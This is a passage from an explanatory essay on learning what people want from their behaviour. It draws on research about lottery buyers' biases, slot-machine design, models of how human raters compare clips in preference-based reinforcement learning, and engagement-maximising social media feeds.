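| Wrong beliefs about returns | What percentage of ticket money goes out in prizes? | 60 percent |
| Overrating money | How much would an extra $100,000 of winnings raise life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10? | 0.071 points, based on a study of real winners |

They then estimated how spending varied with these answers among people with similar demographics, attitudes to risk and enjoyment of the lottery, and used the estimates to predict what each person would spend if they had given the unbiased answers. Suppose a man spends 15 dollars a month, about the survey average, and the regression associates his biases with an increase of 0.5 in ln(spending + 1). Without those biases, his predicted spending is 16/e^0.5 − 1, or 8.70 dollars, which is 42 percent less.

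Across the whole sample, the predicted fall in sales was 43 percent. Given how buyers respond to prices, the price of a $2 ticket would have to rise by about $1.10 to reduce sales that much.

Lockwood and colleagues estimate that one of the biases lowers lottery spending by about 10 percent. People believed on average that 29 percent of ticket money is paid out in prizes, when the true figure is 60 percent. But the question was about lottery tickets nationwide, and most of those are scratch cards, which pay out a larger share than Mega Millions and Powerball. Those two games pay out only about 30 percent, so the average answer is nearly right for them. An assistant would misinform a Powerball buyer if it told her that 60 percent of ticket money goes to prizes.

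Lockwood and colleagues stress that the 43 percent is a prediction from a regression and doesn't show how much spending biases cause. People who are bad at arithmetic may also have fewer other amusements nearby, and in that case teaching them arithmetic wouldn't change their spending much. Spending could also affect answers to the self-control question, since people who spend a lot have more reason to say they play too much.

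The enjoyment questions could distort the figure in the other direction. A man who overestimates his chance of winning will probably enjoy imagining the win more, so comparing him only with people who enjoy it equally hides part of the mistake's effect on his spending. Whether to include such questions matters, because adding the ones about enjoyment and risk raised the share of variation in spending that the regression explained from 16 to 36 percent and weakened the link between spending and the biases.

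The survey answers were noisy. When Lockwood and colleagues surveyed the same people again a year later, overconfidence in the first year barely predicted overconfidence in the second. After they corrected for this noise, only weak self-control and financial illiteracy were still clearly associated with spending, although the overall figure rose slightly, to 47 percent. The reported spending also adds up to only 47 billion dollars a year nationally, while the actual total is 87 billion. That would be a serious problem if the most biased buyers were the ones who underreported. Lockwood and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the two years' answers, but that check would miss anyone who underreported equally in both years.

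### Whether the rest is enjoyment

To relate spending to the weight of 221, Lockwood and colleagues assumed that a fixed share of the excess weight is bias. They then found the share whose removal would reduce sales by as much as the survey predicted. The share averaged about 30 percent, ranging from 17 percent for occasional buyers with middle or high incomes to 33 percent for heavy spenders with high incomes.

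Lockwood and colleagues count the other 70 percent, the demand left over after bias, as something the buyer really values. In the published abstract, they attribute it to "other factors such as anticipatory utility or entertainment value". There is evidence that buyers do value some of it. People who say the lottery is fun spend more, and 71 percent of respondents said they play the right amount.

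But the 70 percent is what remains after subtracting the biases that the survey detected, not a direct measurement of enjoyment. It may include other things, just as the roulette player's constant for playing covered both excitement and a free drink. None of the six measures covers people's estimates of their chance of winning the jackpot, and overestimating that chance is the mistake that would most directly produce a weight of 221. The numeracy questions may detect some of this error, but a woman who is good at percentages could still picture 1 in 300 million as something like 1 in a million, because she has no experience of either.

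This affects whether the lottery does more good than harm. In Lockwood and colleagues' model, Mega Millions and Powerball do more good, largely because the state gets the revenue. If there were no bias, the best policy would be to take almost nothing from the players. The lottery would do net harm if bias were 2.19 times the baseline estimate, which means roughly 66 percent of the excess weight instead of about 30 percent. For bias to be that high, a little over half of the supposed enjoyment would also have to be error, which the survey doesn't rule out.

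### Wanting and liking

A lottery buyer waits days for a result, while a slot-machine player gets one within seconds and can bet again at once. Lockwood and colleagues warn that their results are of little use for understanding other forms of gambling. In fast games, a player may also keep going without expecting to win or enjoying the game much.

The best-known explanation of how this could happen comes from research on drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) restate a theory they first published in 1993, which distinguishes liking, the pleasure of getting a reward, from wanting, the pull of a reward or a reminder of it. Wanting in this sense depends on the brain chemical dopamine. It can happen unconsciously, and it isn't the same as judging that something would be good to have.

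Their early evidence came from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do. After researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain, the rats never chose to eat, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. Boosting dopamine made rats pursue food harder, but they didn't seem to like it more.

According to the theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems oversensitive to reminders of the drug, and the change can last for years. Their wanting grows, while their liking stays level or declines. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking "remained high and stable". They also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another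 for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A reward model fitted to the presses would score the low dose higher than the salt water, even though the users reported no feeling that corresponded to the difference.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* defines wanting as "irrational" when decision utility, the value that drives the choice, is far above predicted utility, the value the person expects to get. Preference learning from behaviour estimates decision utility.

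Robinson and Berridge first applied the theory to drugs and later extended it to gambling. The most striking evidence for the extension comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Without medication, they are less prone than others to compulsive behaviour. But when they take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors, up to 45 percent develop strong new urges, which in some cases lead to compulsive gambling or shopping. It is hard to see how these drugs would give someone false beliefs about the odds. Uncertainty may also add to wanting. Rats are more attracted to a signal that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food. Part of the pull of an uncertain result may therefore be unrelated to the enjoyable suspense that Ely and colleagues modelled.

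The evidence is weaker for ordinary problem gamblers. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine in gambling disorder* calls the findings on dopamine mixed. It describes an experiment in which some people with gambling disorder and some healthy volunteers released dopamine while gambling, and the amount did not differ between the groups. Other researchers doubt that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory, in which the same built-in or learned goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and why it enjoys getting it.

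File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, used a questionnaire to look for the split between liking and wanting. It covered fourteen substances and activities, from alcohol and gambling to social media, and the 749 participants were mostly Hungarian internet users. Participants imagined they were about to start each one they admitted to overdoing, then rated how good it would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. Heavier users said they would need more willpower but didn't expect to feel any better, which fits the theory. But needing willpower may reflect weak self-control as much as strong wanting, and a questionnaire can't detect wanting that people don't notice in themselves.

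### Nearly winning

Slot machines offer a more direct test, because designers can change what a losing spin looks like. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) had 40 volunteers play a machine with two reels of six pictures each. The player chose a picture on the left reel in some rounds, and the computer chose it in others. The right reel then spun. One time in six it stopped on the chosen picture, and the player won 50 pence. Two times in six it stopped one position away, which was a near-miss. Otherwise it stopped further off. After each round, players rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue.

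A near-miss pays the same as any other miss. When players had picked the picture themselves, they found near-misses less pleasant than other misses but were keener to keep playing after them. Near-misses didn't make them keener when the computer had picked. The effect came mostly from spins in which the chosen picture stopped just past the winning position. In a second group of 15 people, brain scans showed that near-misses activated some of the same areas as wins.

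Clark and colleagues suggest that players take a near-miss as a sign that they are getting better. That would be sensible in darts, where landing close to the target shows that the aim is improving, but a near-miss on a slot machine is not evidence of skill. If this explanation is right, the extra keenness comes partly from a mistake about skill, and a player who understood the machine might no longer feel it.

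The finding that pleasure and keenness moved in opposite directions, which is what makes the result interesting for a learner, has not held up. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, repeated the test with online players and again found that near-misses made people keener to continue. They also played faster and bet more on the next spin. But they rated near-misses as more pleasant than other misses, so their keenness could have been plain enjoyment.

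Wanting to keep playing is also different from playing for longer. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed half a century of research and found little consistent evidence that near-misses make people play for longer. Their own experiments, with pigeons and then with people, found no such effect. They also found a flaw in an often-cited experiment that had reported the effect. Its machine gave 12 near-misses and 9 wins in the opening phase, and every win came right after a near-miss, so a near-miss was followed by a win 75 percent of the time. Continuing after a near-miss was therefore the right decision on that machine, but casino machines have no such pattern.

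### Losses that come with a fanfare

The evidence is firmer on another design feature, which researchers call a loss disguised as a win. Modern machines let people bet on many lines at once. If a woman bets a dollar across twenty lines and gets 20 cents back on one of them, she has lost 80 cents, but the lights flash and the winning music plays.

Myles, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation*, randomly assigned 940 people to watch one of two short videos of slot-machine play. Each video contained two real wins, and one also contained three disguised losses. The viewers then estimated how many times the player had won more than the bet. The average estimate was 2.14 among those who saw no disguised losses and 3.02 among those who saw three. People at high risk of gambling problems made the same mistake,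 so experience doesn't seem to prevent it.

The viewers weren't playing, so the experiment shows a false belief but not how it affects behaviour. *An empirical real-world study of losses disguised as wins in electronic gaming machines* (2016) examined 2,035,339 bets that 8,636 people made on a single day. Gamblers were more likely to bet again after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one. The fanfare may not fully explain this, because a disguised loss also returns part of the stake, which leaves more to bet with.

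Disguised losses deceive players, but removing them might also take away some of the fun. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* reports that most players preferred a machine with winning sounds, and that these sounds made them overestimate their wins even more. A learner that observes players choosing the noisy machine is therefore observing both a taste for the sounds and a mistake about the money, and the mistake may be part of why players enjoy the sounds.

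Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True Nature...*, played an unpleasant sound after disguised losses instead. Players normally pause longer after a win than after a loss, and the unpleasant sound made their pauses after disguised losses more like those after ordinary losses. A designer could go further and keep the cheerful music for real wins only. Players who came for the music would still hear some, and those who stayed because they thought they were ahead would learn that they were not.

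### Why longer play need not mean more pleasure

Suppose that after every spin a player either plays again or goes home, and that the logistic formula gives the probability of each choice. If playing again scores d points more than going home, the average number of further spins is e^d. If d is 4, the player averages about 55 more spins.

Ann enjoys each spin 4 points more than going home, after accounting for its cost. Beth would be 1 point better off going home, but the lights and the last near-miss add 5 points of wanting. Each plays 55 more spins on average, and a learner that infers enjoyment from time at the machine estimates it at 4 points for both. A new version of the game then adds another point of wanting for Beth. She plays about 148 spins, and the learner raises its estimate of her enjoyment to 5, even though each spin is still worse for her than going home.

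Beth is an invented, extreme case. Someone whose wanting grows while her liking holds steady might still enjoy every extra spin, and might or might not think the spins worth the money. According to the theory, reminders trigger wanting in bursts, so Beth's wanting should be weaker away from the machine. That suggests a way to tell her from Ann. If the casino wrote to both women a week before their visit, offering to limit them to 20 spins, Beth would have reason to accept, but Ann wouldn't.

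Some players who stay too long are enjoying themselves. Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect...*, studied dark flow, a trance-like state in which the game takes up all of a player's attention. They describe it as pleasurable but maladaptive. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* proposes that for some depressed players the trance is a refuge from brooding. If so, they get something valuable from the machine, and the hours they spend there reflect how bad they feel away from it. An assistant that knew only the hours would recommend more slots instead of asking what was wrong, as a friend would.

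### Most of the players and most of the money

Most gamblers don't have Beth's problem, and many would find this concern patronising. Clark and colleagues estimate that gambling becomes dysfunctional for 1 to 5 percent of people. In the lottery survey, more people said they play too little than too much. Benjamin Lockwood told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that he had been sceptical of lotteries but became convinced that people get real enjoyment from them. Given a choice between keeping the existing state lotteries and abolishing them, he would "probably leave them in place".

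Buyers' beliefs about the payout are perhaps the best evidence that many of them play for entertainment. The average respondent thought that players lose 71 cents of every dollar, and 65 percent expected to do no better or worse than the average player. People who believe that and still buy a ticket are unlikely to think of it as an investment. Many of them must be paying for something else, and entertainment is the obvious candidate.

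Spending, however, is far more concentrated than playing. Over 40 percent of respondents spent nothing on the lottery, while the top tenth of spenders accounted for 56 percent of the money. So most players could be content even if a large part of the revenue comes from people who aren't. If a learner is trained on randomly drawn tickets, more than half will come from that top tenth, and what it learns about "the typical buyer" will mostly be about them.

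Heavy spending isn't proof of harm either. Lockwood and colleagues attribute only a third of the excess weight to bias, even for the most biased group of heavy spenders. But these buyers would also be harmed most if that estimate is too low. When the researchers doubled the bias in their model, the lottery was still slightly beneficial overall, but the heaviest spenders were worse off for having it. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that monthly spending limits could help. A limit of 50 dollars, for example, wouldn't affect someone who buys one ticket a week. It would stop some people from spending money they had meant to keep, but it would also restrict a rich enthusiast who knows the odds and loves the draw.

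## The rater who compares short clips of behaviour

A rater, unlike a gambler or a tennis fan, chooses on behalf of a machine, usually for a wage. She watches two clips of a robot or a game character, each a second or two long, and picks the one that shows better behaviour. Engineers fit a reward model to hundreds or thousands of these choices and train the machine to score highly on it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this method work on complex tasks. They used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a movement that would be hard to specify in a formula. For each of several Atari games, contractors made 5,500 comparisons, taking three to five seconds over each one.

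The instructions told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. Judging only what a clip shows is hard. Suppose that in one clip a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other a car scrapes the wall and gets away. Nothing bad has happened in the first clip, but most people would prefer the second. Christiano and colleagues' contractors looked ahead in a racing game where the aim was to overtake other cars, and tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

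### Three models of the rater

A learner has to assume something about how the rater scores a clip. Here, rₜ is the reward at step t, and s₀ and s_T are the situations at the start and end of the clip. V\*(s) is the total reward the best possible behaviour would collect from situation s onwards. V(s) is the total the rater expects from there, rightly or wrongly.

partial return = Σ rₜ

regret = V\*(s₀) − (Σ rₜ + V\*(s_T))

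bootstrapped return = Σ rₜ + V(s_T)

Partial return, which Christiano and colleagues used, adds up the reward inside the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Flawless play has zero regret even if it starts from a hopeless position. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed bootstrapped return, which adds the reward the rater expects after the clip ends. Each model puts the difference between the two clips' scores into the logistic formula, with lower regret counting as better.

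The regret formula above applies when each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, Knox and colleagues compare the average result of each action with that of the best action, which removes the effect of luck. Suppose a clip shows a woman buying a lottery ticket and winning. Partial return ranks it above a clip in which she walks past the shop. If only money counts, regret ranks it below, because buying the ticket was a bad decision even though she won.

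Judging by results can hide what the machine ought to do. Suppose a robot can press a button that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal chances. It should press, but if the win were only 9 points, it shouldn't. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above not pressing, and not pressing above losing, in both cases. Her choices therefore never show whether the robot should press. A rater who always picks the lower regret favours pressing in the first case and not pressing in the second. (If the first rater made random errors, and made more of them when scores were close, her errors would supply the missing information.)

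### Two clips in a corridor

In an example adapted from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot stands in cell 2 of a six-cell corridor that is closed at both ends. It loses 1 point for each step, and reaching the treasure in cell 6 earns 10 points and ends the run. One clip shows the robot stepping left to cell 1, and the other shows it stepping right to cell 3. After that step, the robot can earn at most 5 more points from cell 1 or 7 more from cell 3.

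Both clips have a partial return of −1, so that model predicts an even split. The step right has no regret, and the step left has a regret of 2, because the robot has to walk back. Bootstrapped return depends on what the rater believes. If she knows the corridor is closed, the left clip scores 4 and the right clip scores 6. A second rater may think the ends join up, as in some old video games, so that one more step left would reach the treasure. For that rater, the left clip scores 8 and the right clip still scores 6.

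Suppose both raters choose by bootstrapped return. A 2-point lead means that the first rater picks the right-hand clip 88 percent of the time and the second picks the left-hand clip just as often. Cell 1 contains no prize, but a learner that knows the layout, the penalty for each step and the value of the treasure has to infer whether there is a one-time prize there. The table shows the prize each learner would infer.

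| Learner's model | From the rater who knows the corridor is closed | From the rater who thinks the ends join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | −2 | 2 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0, after a second comparison | 0, after a second comparison |

Partial return can explain a preference only by something inside the clip, so it misinterprets both raters. Regret interprets the first rater correctly, but it assumes that raters know the layout. It can explain the second rater's choices only if the dead end holds a prize worth at least 2 points more than the walk back loses. A robot trained on that reward would visit the dead end before going for the treasure.

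Bootstrapped return can explain either preference by what the rater expects to happen next, but this pair of clips can't rule out a prize. The second comparison uses two clips that both end in cell 2, one after a visit to cell 1 and the other after a visit to cell 3. Because the clips end in the same cell, the rater expects the same thing to follow each of them. She picks each clip half the time, so there is no prize. Neither partial return nor regret can fit both of the second rater's comparisons, whatever the size of the prize.

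### What people did in the delivery task

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After dropping people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

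Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Regret's average loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choices people made. Even when the difference in partial return was the same, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

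The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret learner more often produced a van that drove almost as well as possible, and with 180 or more, both learners always did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, takes a stronger position on the older partial return model, calling it rarely accurate because people are seldom indifferent to where a clip starts, where it ends and how lucky the agent was.

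### Separating goals from beliefs

The participants in the delivery task had learned how the grid worked, but raters often know less about what they are judging. For *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had compared clips of a robot arm moving cans into bins. One man thought at first that the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. He changed his priorities when he saw the robot pick up a fallen can. He presumably wanted the can in the bin throughout, but a learner that ignored his beliefs would have inferred that his values had changed.

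Marklund and Van Roy prove that a learner can separate a rater's goals from her beliefs under certain conditions. A sum of rewards must be able to represent what she wants from the whole future, and she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. She must also imagine that the clip makes no difference in the very long run, which could fail if she thought one clip left the robot broken for good. Under these conditions, if a reward and a set of expectations together fit all her choices, that reward ranks futures as she does, even if her expectations are wrong.

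This result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, because its conditions specify how the rater turns her wants and beliefs into choices. It also assumes that the learner can find out her preference between every possible pair of clips. In a simulation on a grid of only 25 cells, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recovered the same goal from two simulated raters, even though one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. Comparing clips that ended in the same cell made learning faster.

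Ignoring expectations can have bad effects even when the rater's beliefs are correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe an agent trained on human preferences to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The character has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward model gave points for getting close to the key. The raters presumably wanted the character to get the key, but under the learned reward, being on the ladder was valuable in itself. This is the reverse of a learner mistaking a gambler's enjoyment for a desire to win.

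Marklund and colleagues prove that a small error of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. In their example, a machine must pass through a penalised stage to reach a large reward, and then wait a long time before it can try again. If the learner counts even a small share of the rater's expectations as reward, and the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough, the machine stays in the penalised stage forever.

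A reward model may give higher scores to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, even when the rater doesn't look ahead. In some of Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, a program compared clips using only the reward within each one, and the researchers suggest that the reward model still did this.

Partial return also leaves a constant undetermined. Adding the same amount to every score made no difference for the lottery ticket, but it matters when a robot collects reward at every step and can end the run early. A robot that loses 1 point per step scores best by reaching its goal quickly, but if we add 2 points to every step, it scores higher by never arriving. Clips of equal length all gain the same amount, so the rater's choices fit both versions of the reward equally well.

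### Telling raters how to judge

Researchers can train raters to follow a chosen preference model instead of looking for the model that describes them best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each clip, and taught others to work it out. For a third set of participants, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage regret.

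| What the researchers did | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the score beside each clip | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate the score | Significant | Significant |
| Taught them on the delivery task, then tested them on a different one | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | Small but significant | Not significant |

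The first experiment had about 40 people in each group and the others had 9 or 10, so the null results are weak evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new task tired people. Untrained raters' choices were also already close to what regret predicts. On the new task, regret described their choices better than partial return described the choices of people trained to use partial return.

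The training usually improved the learned rewards, but not always. On the delivery task, people who learned to judge by partial return followed the model closely, but the reward learned from their choices produced comparatively poor driving.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. But if a rater concentrates on immediate outcomes, her answers no longer provide evidence about where she thinks the clip is heading. The researchers suggest asking different questions separately and combining the answers. For example, answers about outcomes would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and answers about decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

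### When a clip is exciting to watch

All three models assume that the rater is scoring the agent's task, and none has a term for how exciting the clip is to watch. A van that just misses a sheep and a van that passes it at a safe distance can have the same partial return, regret and bootstrapped return. Suppose a rater picks the near miss 73 percent of the time because it is more fun to watch. A learner using partial return would assign an extra point of reward to driving close to sheep, and the trained van would do it whenever it lost less than a point elsewhere by doing so. But the rater may have enjoyed watching the near miss without wanting a real van to drive that way.

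Knox and colleagues' data can't show how often this happens, because the researchers excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, taking this as a sign of confusion or inattention. That was reasonable for a delivery task, but it would also have excluded people who understood the task and thought the crash was funny.

Other studies suggest that appearance matters to raters, but they don't show that entertainment does. The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed mostly cared about safety and efficiency, but many also mentioned smooth movement. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward, because a robot that scores well can look clumsy. The volunteers may have found the smoother clip more pleasant to watch, or they may have thought that a good robot shouldn't be clumsy.

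Nobody seems to have tested whether excitement changes raters' choices and, through them, the reward that a machine learns. In the closest study, *What makes an action sequence enjoyable to watch?* (Chou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 864 people watched short clips of a fish swimming through gaps between pipes. The fish got past exactly ten obstacles in every clip. One group rated how much they enjoyed the clips, another how difficult the course looked, and a third how much danger the fish seemed to be in. Clips that looked more difficult were rated more enjoyable (a correlation of 0.68), but danger had no detectable relationship with enjoyment. Near misses may therefore be less of a problem than the van example suggests, at least in ten-second clips of a simple game.

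Chou and colleagues asked about enjoyment, not about which fish had played better, and they didn't train a reward model. If people had compared these clips to train one, it could have learned their preference for difficult-looking courses as though it were part of the task. A direct test would ask one group about enjoyment and another about which fish played better, train a reward model on the second group's answers, and check whether the resulting agent sought out difficult courses even when they brought no other benefit.

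Raters could also give their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people label the reasons for each choice, and the reward model learns to predict both the reasons and the reward. If "exciting to watch" were one of the labels, engineers could try to keep it from affecting the score. But they would have to trust people to know their own reasons, and nearly half of Chou and colleagues' participants mentioned danger or something similar when explaining their ratings.

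## The reader whose feed is ranked by clicks and time

The raters who compared clips knew they were teaching a machine. A man using a social media app probably isn't thinking about that, but he teaches one anyway, because the app records which posts he opens and how long he stays on each. A ranking algorithm predicts which posts he will engage with most and puts them at the top of his feed.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host wonders whether to refill it. She may love chips and want more, but she may also be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else, even while he is refilling it. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could be more confident that she wanted a refill.

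The host in this story means well, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform does too. It wants its users to be happy and goes wrong only because it takes their behaviour as a record of what they want. (Real platforms also sell advertising, which gives them a second reason to keep people scrolling.)

### An impulsive reader and a reflective one

The model divides the reader into two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. If a post appeals to system 1, he goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and it regains control whenever a post fails to appeal to system 1. Before opening the app, system 2 takes into account how long system 1 is likely to keep him there.

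| Quantity | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| v̄, the value | What an average post is worth to system 2 while he still wants to read |
| W, the alternative | What he would get from spending the same time on something else |
| q, the span | The chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more |
| p, the moreishness | The chance that a post appeals to system 1 and carries him on to the next |

A visit has two phases. In the first he wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post gives him v̄ − W more than the alternative would. In the second he has had enough but keeps reading until a post fails to appeal to system 1. This phase averages p/(1 − p) posts, and each one costs him W, because the model gives him no further value once he has had enough. Adding the phases together gives

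average posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value per visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, he doesn't open the app. The four feeds below, all with v̄ = 2 and W = 1, show how the two can differ.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Net value per visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One that interests him for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
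| One that is more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| One that is more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | None, as he stays away | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise his average visit from 5 posts to 9. A platform that tracks only this average can't tell them apart, although one nearly doubles what he gets from a visit and the other cuts it by four fifths. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, his visits get longer until p reaches 5/6, when he reads 10 posts and is no better off than if he had stayed away. Beyond that he quits, so the platform would see him read more and more and then suddenly delete his account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed that maximises reading always leaves the reader with a net value of zero.

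### When more reading is good for the reader

Some moreishness can be worth having, because a post that keeps him reading may also be one he is glad to have read. If v̄ is 2 + p, so that more moreish posts are also better, and the other numbers stay the same, he is best off when p is about 0.55. He then reads 6.2 posts for a net value of 6.5, compared with 5 when p is zero. But a platform that maximises reading will raise p to about 0.9, where he reads 14.5 posts for a net value of zero.

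Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed a reader reads most can be worse for him than his best feed in only two ways. It may give him a stronger urge to keep reading, or it may hold his interest for longer while giving him less per post, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have done. The second can happen even if he has perfect self-control.

Maximising engagement works well when no available feed is very moreish and all have about the same value per post. For example, suppose every feed has p at most 0.05 and v̄ within 0.1 of 2, and he would read 5 posts a visit on the feed that suits him best. The paper's theorem then guarantees that the most-read feed gives him at most about 1.1 less net value than that feed.

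The model treats system 2's preferences as the reader's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say no learner can do without. System 1 has its own utility in the model, but that utility is never added to the reader's total. If the twelfth post makes him laugh after he has decided that he should stop, the model counts only the lost time. That seems right when he wants to keep scrolling but doesn't enjoy it. When he does enjoy it, some of the posts are presumably worth the time.

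The platform can't observe p, q or v̄, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest indirect ways to learn about them. The platform could survey people after visits of different lengths. Satisfaction should eventually rise with the length of the visit if span is greater than moreishness, and fall if moreishness is greater. The platform could also put a suggested break into the feed. Readers who are still interested will scroll past it, but those kept there only by system 1 get a chance to leave, so if many people leave at the breaks, the feed is probably moreish. Autoplay does the opposite by removing a stopping point. If switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

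A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay and subtract that from how long they stayed. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the difference, because someone who never opens the app spends no unwanted time on it.

### Retraining a feed by refusing things

The reader could try to correct the algorithm himself by ignoring posts he doesn't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. A woman using a music service while she works wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Her system 2 decides whether she starts listening to a recommendation, and her system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises listening time and adjusts its recommendations to what she accepts.

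Refusing the singer costs her something now, because she would have enjoyed the song a little. If enough other listeners want the singer, the algorithm will start with those songs, and refusing them is worth it to her only if

her horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is her reward from calm music and r(a) is her reward from the singer. Her horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the current one. If the rewards are 5 and 4, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If they are 5 and 4.9, she has to look more than 50 ahead, but she also loses less by giving in. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts every song by the singer, and the algorithm carries on as before.

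A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if clicking it is a small nuisance. Suppose the singer's songs hold her twice as long as calm music does and each click takes 0.5 off her reward. With rewards of 5 and 4, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. She also no longer has to refuse every song, and can listen to just under half of them if she clicks each time. These are best cases, because Shirali assumes that listeners know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of listener behaves. Real buttons may help less. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people often struggled to bring their recommendations into line with what they said they wanted, even with such controls.

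### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli and colleagues measured how far Twitter's ranking differed from what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and had them install a browser extension. For each person they collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order without being told which feed each came from. One question was whether they wanted to be shown tweets like the one they were rating.

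| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent first, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger that the tweet expresses | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the author's | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader feels | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader feels | +0.12 |

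Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so by that measure they preferred it. When asked, however, users said they liked it only slightly better overall, and they liked it less for political tweets. This gap between time spent and stated preference is narrower than complaints about social media might suggest, and the ranking made readers a little happier as well as angrier.

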